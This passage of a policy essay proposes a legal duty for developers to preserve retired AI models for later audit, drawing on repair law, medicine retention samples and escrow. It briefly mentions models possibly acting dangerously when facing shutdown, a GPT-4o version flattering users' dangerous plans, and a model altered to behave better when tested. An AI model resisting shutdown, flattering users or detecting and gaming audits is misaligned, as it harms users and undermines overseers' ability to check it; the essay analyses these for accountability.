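In the EU, a data protection authority can order a developer to erase a model if the developer unlawfully used personal data to build it. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, treats erasing a model as one of several possible measures, along with fines, temporary limits on the use of the data, and erasing part of the training data. An authority must consider whether a measure is proportionate, and can weigh the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the developer could put things right by retraining. Even if retraining satisfied the authority, it would produce a new snapshot, which might not satisfy an auditor.

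How data protection law affects an archive depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training data, or get such data from its answers, even by accident. The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to running a model that passes this test, even if it was trained unlawfully.

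If the model does not pass, storing its weights counts as processing personal data, and the developer would still need a lawful reason to keep them after retiring the model. But the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply to data that somebody needs for a legal claim, and in some cases people can ask an organisation to store their data but stop using them. The EDPB's opinion does not bind the UK's regulator, although UK law has kept most of the same rules.

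### Custody and testing before deletion

A court could have an independent custodian hold the only remaining copy of a model instead of ordering the company to destroy it. The company would lose the use of the model, which is the main purpose of the FTC's orders, but an investigator could still apply to examine it. US copyright law already lets courts impound infringing articles during a case, and its provision for "other reasonable disposition" might allow custody afterwards.

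A court could also keep the encrypted weights itself, but few courts have experience of guarding files that a foreign government might want to steal. Whoever held the weights would also need working software and hardware to run the model. If a company had unlawfully trained the model on photos of people's faces, those people might reasonably object to anyone keeping it.

Another possibility is to test the model before deleting it. Ninety days is long enough for a substantial audit. Renting chips for a trillion-weight model for that period would cost about $52,000 at the prices used earlier. The expert could save every answer for later investigators. Everalbum had only 30 days to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, so any tests that needed those photos would have had to be done before the photos were deleted.

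But saved answers might not settle a question raised later. Testing is also less suitable for a very dangerous model, since running the model makes it easier to steal.

### Keeping models for their own sake

Some writers want developers to keep old weights because the models might have interests. Häggström agrees that this possibility deserves some precaution. He rejects the related argument that keeping the weights will discourage models from behaving dangerously when they face shutdown. He thinks a developer should not have released a model it has to appease.

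*Model weight preservation* supports Anthropic's promise mainly as a precedent for taking models' interests seriously, and doubts that preserving weights helps any model survive. The essay compares weights to DNA. If scientists used a dead person's DNA to create happy clones, the dead person would not have survived as one of them.

A model's survival may depend on the particular machines that ran it. If so, one stored copy would not be enough, and keeping all the machines would cost at least a million times as much, according to chatbot estimates the essay's author obtained. Some Claude models the author asked answered that they would prefer developers to modify their weights rather than preserve them exactly, but an auditor would need the unmodified version. The need for evidence is a much firmer basis for a legal duty, because it is so uncertain whether models have interests or whether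 storage would serve them.

### Deleting a model or restricting access to it

Many reasons for withdrawing a model from the public are not reasons to delete it. The version of GPT-4o that praised users' dangerous plans in April 2025 was a risk to the people who relied on it, but an investigator could study it under supervision without exposing them to it again. A newspaper that fears losing readers to a chatbot loses very little if an auditor tests how a restricted model sorts job applications. The developer can protect its trade secrets by letting the auditor see the model's answers but not its weights.

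Deletion is easier to justify when even secure storage would leave a serious risk. A model that could help someone kill large numbers of people is one example, and a model that could reveal intimate facts about people who want it destroyed may be another. Deterring unlawful data collection is a weaker reason, because a company loses just as much if an independent custodian takes the model away permanently. But a developer under a deletion order cannot decide on its own to give the model to a custodian instead. If it thinks somebody may need the model as evidence, it has to ask the court or regulator for an exception before the deadline.

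## Designing a duty to keep retired models open to audit

A preservation duty would require a developer to keep a retired model in a condition that lets outsiders run and examine it. Repair law is a useful starting point, but a buyer's right to a repair comes from a contract, and an auditor usually has no contract with the developer. That right also often ends in a payment, which would not answer an auditor's question. Finally, a repair is meant to remove the fault, while an auditor needs the fault left as it was.

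### What researchers have already proposed

Wolfrath and colleagues want medical journals to require papers to report the exact model snapshot used, just as clinical studies must report drug lot numbers. For work that must stay repeatable for years, they recommend using open-weight models and archiving the weights alongside the paper. Dong and colleagues want lasting access to models to be a shared responsibility, backed by public investment and open alternatives. Neither proposal would preserve a server-only model, because researchers never had the weights for a journal to archive.

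In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited models from five developers by asking them whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, changing only the founder's name and university. The first round, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, two had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same channel. The fourth, the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, still favoured founders from elite universities, but only about four-fifths as strongly as before. OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027.

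Facchini proposes that developers name the exact model in every response, keep fixed versions stable and give binding notice of changes. A deprecation notice would trigger a new audit. An employer would then know when an audit had gone out of date, but these measures would not let anyone examine the old model afterwards.

Facchini also suggests auditing a developer's whole line of models, because the bias persisted from one model to the next. Its size changed, however, which weakens a serious argument against a preservation duty, that an auditor could perhaps test a successor instead. On the same day in September 2026, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities €12,966 more on average, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol gave them €24,987 more. Between DeepSeek's old model and its successor, the gap among founders who received funding fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, but the gap in the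 chance of receiving any funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who tested only the successor would have found a bias but misjudged its effect on founders under the old model.

Auditing methods will change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that there is no generally accepted, detailed set of criteria for auditing advanced models. A developer could pass every test available in 2026, and an auditor in 2030 could still have a reasonable question that the results don't answer. That is a good reason to keep the model as well as its test results.

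### Who would owe the duty

Under the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, the shop owes the buyer a repair, but the separate duty to supply spare parts falls on the manufacturer. Placing the duty on the maker suits AI models better, because a business that only uses a model does not have the weights and so cannot preserve them. The developer should therefore keep the weights, the serving stack and its own system prompts and filters.

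A business that uses a model should also keep its own records. If an employer sorts job applications with a chatbot, it has the instructions it wrote, the documents it connected and the record of which model snapshot it used. The developer may never have seen some of these. An auditor would need these records as well as the developer's, so a duty on the developer alone would often fail.

Many developers are outside the UK. The EU's repair directive deals with foreign manufacturers by passing the duty to repair to their authorised representative in the EU, to the importer if there is no representative, and to the distributor if there is no importer either. A UK law could similarly require a developer to appoint a British representative, and pass the duty to the cloud platform that sold the model if the developer appointed nobody. A representative without the weights could not run the model,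 so the law would also have to require the developer to give its representative access to the model or deposit a copy with somebody in the UK.

### Access for people without a contract

English law allows a contract to give enforceable rights to someone who did not sign it. An employer could therefore ask a developer to agree that rejected applicants' experts may run the model. But few employers would ask for a term that lets strangers investigate them, and developers' standard terms offer far less. Facchini examined the public terms of six companies and found that none guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice, for example, is in its documentation, not its commercial terms. Large customers may have negotiated something better in private.

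Legislation can avoid the problem by giving access to a class of people, whether or not they bought the product. The parts duty already does this, since a registered repairer can order a circuit board without having bought the dishwasher. Manufacturers run that registration themselves, but letting developers register auditors would be a mistake, because a manufacturer earns money from selling a spare part, while a developer may have a great deal to lose from an auditor's findings.

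A public body should therefore decide who may examine a model. Courts and regulators should have access whenever they need it for a case. An individual with an arguable complaint could nominate an expert, who would have to show technical competence and agree to keep trade secrets confidential. Academic researchers could also apply, but would have lower priority than people whose jobs, health or money were at stake. Every auditor would send questions and receive answers without handling the weights.

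### What can be learned from samples of medicines

Drug manufacturers have to keep samples for later testing, which is closer to what an auditor needs than a store of spare parts. US rule 21 CFR 211.170 requires a reserve sample of each batch of a finished medicine. The manufacturer must store it in the same type of container it uses for sale, and keep at least twice the amount needed for nearly all the required tests. For most medicines, the manufacturer must also visually check samples from representative batches for deterioration at least once a year.

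Most of this carries over well to AI models. A snapshot corresponds to a batch, and the serving stack corresponds to the container because, like the container, it can affect what the customer receives. The annual inspection would become an annual test in which the developer loads the model and asks it some questions. At the prices used earlier, renting chips for an hour-long test of a model with a trillion weights would cost about $24.

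For software, the double quantity serves as a backup. Testing a tablet destroys it, but running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so one copy is enough for any number of audits. A second copy is still worth keeping in another building in case of fire or a failed disk.

A preserved sample is useful only if it is the product people received. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), addresses this in *Retention Samples*, which covers studies of whether the body absorbs a new version of a drug as well as an approved one. The drug company must send its whole supply to the laboratory that runs the study, which picks the reserve samples at random and keeps them. The company therefore cannot set aside a specially good batch for the regulator or alter the samples later.

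An AI developer could cheat in a similar way by archiving a better-behaved model than the one it sold. To guard against this, the developer would register a digital fingerprint of each snapshot with the public body on the day of release. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Registration would expose a later substitution, but not a developer that registered the wrong model in the first place. To catch that, inspectors could send the same few hundred questions to the public service and the archived copy, and check that the scores were statistically equal.

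Inspections would matter. The FDA reports that missing samples are one of the most common problems its inspectors find at these laboratories, and developers will probably forget to keep old system prompts too.

### When the duty would start and end

A duty to preserve a model snapshot should start when the developer releases it, because the developer may delete it before anyone notices a problem. The duty therefore cannot wait for a fault, as a buyer's right to a repair does, or for an order, as a repairer's right to a part does. The version of GPT-4o that praised dangerous plans was in use for only a few days, so a duty that began with a deprecation notice might not have covered it.

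Seven years after retirement would be a sensible minimum for keeping a model open to audit. In England, a customer harmed by a breach of contract on the model's last day would generally have six years to sue. The seventh year would leave time for the claim to reach the developer and for a court to order it to keep the model longer. Some claims would still come too late, because an injured child can usually sue until the age of 21, which may be well over seven years after the injury.

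The duty therefore needs a way for people to have a model kept for longer. US transport rules on drug testing, quoted in AlcoPro's *How long does the laboratory retain specimens after drug-testing?*, require a laboratory to keep a specimen that tested positive for at least a year. During that year, the employee, the employer or a government agency can ask in writing for more time, for example because of a lawsuit, and the laboratory must agree. For AI models, the public body should decide which requests to grant, because a popular chatbot might otherwise attract thousands from people who miss using it.

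### Keeping the fault

A developer that fixed a biased model would have repaired it in the sense used in section 23 of the *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, but would also have removed what the auditor wanted to examine. The duty to supply spare parts has the same weakness, since a manufacturer can probably comply by supplying a later version of the firmware.

A preservation duty should let developers fix models in service as quickly as they like, provided they keep the version from before the fix. Auditors often need both the fixed version and the earlier one. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people who had found a way to make a system fail wanted to repeat the attack after the fix to see whether it still worked. The study recommends keeping the sequence of prompts, the relevant context and the basis for judging the result. Without the earlier version, nobody could tell whether an attack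 had stopped working because of the fix or had never worked reliably.

A model's output can change even when its weights stay the same. According to Facchini, Anthropic brought its Fable 5 model back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its server configuration a few times a year and that this can change a model's output. Developers should therefore keep a dated record of every filter, default setting and system prompt, with copies of the files.

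The law should define the required condition of a restored model by its result, as section 23 does for repairs. The developer would put a fixed set of questions to the model while it was in service and save each answer. The restored model would then have to achieve scores statistically equal to the original's on the same questions, which is realistic even on newer chips. An auditor who needed identical text, or who was investigating a server fault, could ask for the original configuration if it still existed.

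The developer must also not add anything that makes the model behave better for auditors, such as a stricter filter in front of it. British rules for welding equipment treat a product as non-compliant if it can detect a test and change its performance to get a better result. The same rule would suit restored models.

### Who would pay, and what happens if the developer refuses

A shop pays for a repair because it sold faulty goods. When someone asks for an audit, nobody yet knows whether the model is faulty, so it would be unfair to make the developer pay for everything. The developer should pay for storage and the annual test, and the person asking for the audit should pay the actual cost of running the model. For a trillion-weight model, a week's use of the chips costs about $4,000, plus engineers' time. If the audit uncovered a serious fault, the developer could have to refund the person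 who paid for it.

Many rejected job applicants could not pay $4,000 in advance. The public body could cover the cost from a levy on developers, and could ask several people with questions about the same model to share a week's chip rental. If five people each used a day, each would pay about $800.

A developer should not be able to pay to avoid an audit, because an applicant would still not know whether her name affected the result. The public body therefore needs the power to order the audit, with a penalty for each day of delay. The 15 working days allowed for delivering a spare part would be too short for a model that nobody had run for years. Thirty working days might be reasonable for the first audit, and five for later audits on the same set-up.

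### When the developer has deleted the weights

If a preservation duty had the same impossibility exception as section 23, a developer could end the duty by deleting the weights. It could do this even after a regulator asked to audit the model, and then truthfully reply that nobody could run it. Because storage is cheap, a developer who deleted the weights at that point would probably be doing so more to avoid the audit than to save money.

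The loss itself should therefore be a breach. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took this approach when a laboratory asked whether it could throw away tissue samples from environmental studies. The laboratory kept them in formalin, in vials that did not seal properly, so staff had to keep topping up the liquid. Under the rules, laboratories need to keep fragile specimens only while somebody can still evaluate them. The EPA's *Interpretation of the Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) Regulation* (1993) replied that topping up the vials evidently worked, so the laboratory had to continue. It could discard samples that had deteriorated too far, but if poor storage was the cause, the laboratory would have broken the rules.

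The FDA has an almost identical rule for safety studies, 21 CFR 58.195, and its wording in FindLaw's more recent copy matches the 2001 edition. Applied to AI models, the rule would excuse a developer whose files had become useless through no fault of its own, and penalise one that had deleted or neglected them. Weights do not deteriorate as specimens can, so a developer with two good copies would seldom need the excuse. The rule's time limit would be less suitable for AI models. A laboratory never has to keep fragile specimens longer than the study's records, and the required period for those can be as short as two years.

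The penalty must be large enough to deter deletion, because a developer facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would gladly pay a small fine to get rid of the evidence. Courts could also presume that evidence from the missing model would have supported the other side. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. Because the goldsmith did not produce the jewel, the court told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality. A similar presumption would be fair against a developer that had deleted its model, but not against an employer that had only used it.

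A developer should have a defence if the loss is genuine, for example if a fire and a flood destroyed copies in two cities in the same week. It should also have a defence if a court or regulator ordered deletion, provided the developer had first told that court or regulator about the preservation duty and asked for an exception.

### When running the model is expensive

The EU's repair directive does not let manufacturers refuse a repair because of cost alone. A preservation duty should be equally strict about storage, since a developer that can afford to train a model can afford two disks to store it on.

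The same rule would be too strict for running the model. A developer might face hundreds of requests in the same month, and an old serving stack might need a chip that is now rare. Cost should never justify deleting a model or refusing every request, but the public body should be able to combine requests, rank them by importance, or turn down a test that would add little. It could also let the developer use newer chips unless the auditor had a good reason to need the old ones.

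### What the developer would have to offer instead

The EU directive says the manufacturer "may" offer a refurbished product if a repair is impossible. A developer that cannot restore a model should have to offer the best evidence it still has. A supervised rerun on different hardware would usually be the best substitute. If the weights were gone, the developer could run the closest surviving snapshot and compare its answers with those saved from the original. Logs and old test results would be the last resort.

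European rules require companies that repackage medicines from other countries to keep a sample of the finished pack. GMP Publishing's *EU: GMP Annex 19 Updated* reports that a photograph or digital record is now acceptable if keeping a physical sample is not reasonably feasible. A photograph can show whether the label had the right expiry date, but a chemist cannot use it to test the tablets. Similarly, logs can show an auditor what a chatbot answered, but the auditor cannot use them to test how the model would answer new questions.

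Even very thorough records may not contain everything needed to rerun an audit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a way to check the work of companies that adapt AI models for customers. Its archive has 1,689 source files, and outsiders can use its stored records to check past decisions and repeat the calculations. But the archive leaves out 172 large files of saved model states. To rerun all the audits, an outsider would need those files, the matching versions of the models and data, and suitable hardware.

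A developer should therefore be able to rely on records instead of the model only if it has lost the model through no fault of its own or the auditor agrees that the records are enough. It should also have to list the questions an auditor cannot answer from the records, so that a court does not treat gaps in them as evidence that the model was fair.

### Escrow and publication

Businesses use escrow for software they depend on. The supplier deposits the program's source code with a third party, the escrow agent, who releases it to the customer only on agreed conditions, such as the supplier going out of business. A private contract sets these conditions, so someone outside the contract, such as a rejected job applicant, could not use them. For a preservation duty, legislation would have to set the conditions, and the agent would run the model for an approved auditor instead of handing it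 over.

Escrow is the best protection against a developer that might destroy evidence, because the developer no longer holds the only copies. It also creates another place from which somebody could steal the weights. The escrow agent could keep the files encrypted and offline, but would still need the skill to get a large model running. An untested deposit might turn out, when needed, to lack a tokenizer or a driver.

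For most models, the developer would only need to keep two copies and register their fingerprints. Escrow would be worth the extra risk if the developer was in financial trouble or under investigation. The most dangerous models might need neither arrangement if a regulator decided that deletion was safer.

Publishing the weights at retirement would be simpler for auditors, who could download the model without asking anyone. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) describes a project that collects text written by AI models. The project archives open-weight models whole, but it has to collect text from closed models while they are still running. It did not collect text from the original GPT-3 in time, and the paper calls that model "probably lost forever". OpenAI may still have a copy, but the project has no way to use it.

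A legal requirement to publish retired models would go too far. Nobody could reverse publication if a model later proved dangerous, and competitors would get the developer's work for free. A developer might also avoid the requirement by keeping a model nominally in service at a very high price, so that it never counted as retired. Publication would be better as an optional way to comply with the audit duty, and developers who chose it would still have to preserve the system prompts and filters.

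### A model retired in 2027 and questioned in 2030

Suppose a British investment fund used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 to assess start-ups until OpenAI shut it down on 14 January 2027, as planned. On 1 March 2030, Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, asks whether the model offered less money to founders whose names suggested a particular ethnic origin. What the regulator could find out would depend on which kind of rule applied.

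| Rule | When it would end | Could the regulator have the model run? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair right like section 23 | Up to six years to sue, but only for a consumer who bought the product | No |
| Seven-year parts duty | 14 January 2034 | Perhaps, but OpenAI could offer a later version |
| Sample kept for one year after expiry, as for most US medicines | 14 January 2028 | No |
| Sample kept for five years after approval, as in US drug-absorption studies | 14 April 2030 | Yes, with six weeks to spare |

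Neither the regulator nor the fund can use the repair right, because the regulator bought nothing and the fund is a business, not a consumer. Even a consumer with a good claim would probably receive only money or a newer model without the fault.

The parts duty lasts long enough, because the seven years run from the end of supply, but its wording would cause two problems. It requires manufacturers to give repairers the part itself, which here would mean handing over the weights. It also probably lets manufacturers supply updated software instead of the original. If OpenAI provided a 2030 model that treated every founder equally, it might comply without telling the regulator anything about the 2026 model.

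The rule for medicines preserves the right thing for too short a time. It runs for one year after a medicine's expiry date, which is usually enough because nobody should be taking the medicine by then. Models have no expiry date, and if the year ran from retirement instead, OpenAI could have deleted GPT-4.1 more than two years before the question arose. The FDA's *Retention of bioavailability samples* sets the five-year rule, which runs from the drug's approval. The nearest equivalent for GPT-4.1 is the date in its name, 14 April 2025, so a regulator that asked for the model in May 2030 would be too late. A model that stayed in service for more than five years could lose its protection while people were still using it.

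Under the proposed duty, OpenAI would have to keep the model until at least January 2034. The regulator would ask for a supervised rerun. OpenAI would load the weights, and their fingerprint would have to match the one registered in 2025. The regulator would then submit the fund's old applications with the names changed. This test would work only if the fund had kept the applications and its instructions to the model. If it had deleted them in 2028, the regulator could test the model in general but not the way the fund had used it.

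Facchini's records would be a useful substitute if the model were gone. They show that GPT-4.1 agreed to fund every start-up in the autumn 2026 tests, so any bias was in the amount of funding. But they cover start-ups Facchini invented, not the fund's applicants. Facchini also used only three names for each ethnic origin, and warns that leaving out one name could reverse some of the smaller effects. The regulator could add 50 more names in an afternoon, but only if it still had the model.

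### Small developers

A small company's model is usually cheap to store. One with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes, which costs about 32 cents a month per copy. The greater burden is the staff time to document the serving stack and test it every year, which could be considerable for a company of five people.

Many small companies adapt somebody else's model rather than train their own. They would have to keep only their changes and a record of the exact snapshot they adapted. The FDA's rules on drug-absorption studies let a contractor store its samples with an independent third party, and small AI developers could similarly use a public archive. The law could also exempt hobby projects and models with very few users, unless somebody used them for decisions about things like jobs, credit or medical care.

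The requirements should ease as technology improves. PharmTech (2020) quotes FDA guidance that more sensitive tests now let the agency use smaller samples than it needed in 1993. Likewise, if engineers found a reliable way to run old models on any chip, developers would no longer have to preserve drivers or worry about obsolete hardware.

### Frequent updates

Keeping every version should be affordable even for developers that change their models often. A developer that released a new trillion-weight snapshot every week for seven years would have 364 of them. Storing two copies of each would cost about $14,600 a month, less than the $17,500 it costs to keep one such model running on eight chips. This would be a small expense for a company that could afford to release a model that large every week.

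The annual tests would be a bigger problem, since testing 364 models would take a lot of engineers' time. The rule for medicines requires manufacturers to keep a sample of every batch but lets them inspect only a representative selection, and developers could test their models the same way. They could also skip versions that only their own staff had used, unless an accident had happened.

The number of people affected is a better test for exempting a version than its time in service, and the developer will normally know that number. A model that gives dangerous advice to millions of people for four days matters more than one that sits unused for a year, so a short time in service should not be enough for an exemption.

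### Insolvency

A bankrupt developer cannot pay for storage, and a fine would do little to deter it. The FDA's rules address a similar problem with study samples by requiring a contractor that goes out of business to transfer them to an independent third party and tell the company that commissioned the study where they are. European rules also provide for the transfer of samples when a medicines manufacturer closes, according to GMP Insiders' *Revised EU GMP Annex 19*.

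Transferring an AI model after its developer collapses might be too late. The engineers who understood the serving stack may have left, and whoever manages the insolvency has to put creditors first. Large developers should therefore deposit an encrypted copy of the model as soon as they show signs of financial trouble, and smaller ones could do so at release. Storing two copies of a trillion-weight model for seven years would cost about $3,400, which the developer could pay in advance.

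Creditors could still sell the weights to another company, because the deposited copy would be available only for audits. The buyer would take over the duty along with the model. If nobody bought the model, the agent would keep the deposited copy until the seven years ended, and anyone wanting an audit would pay the agent to run it.
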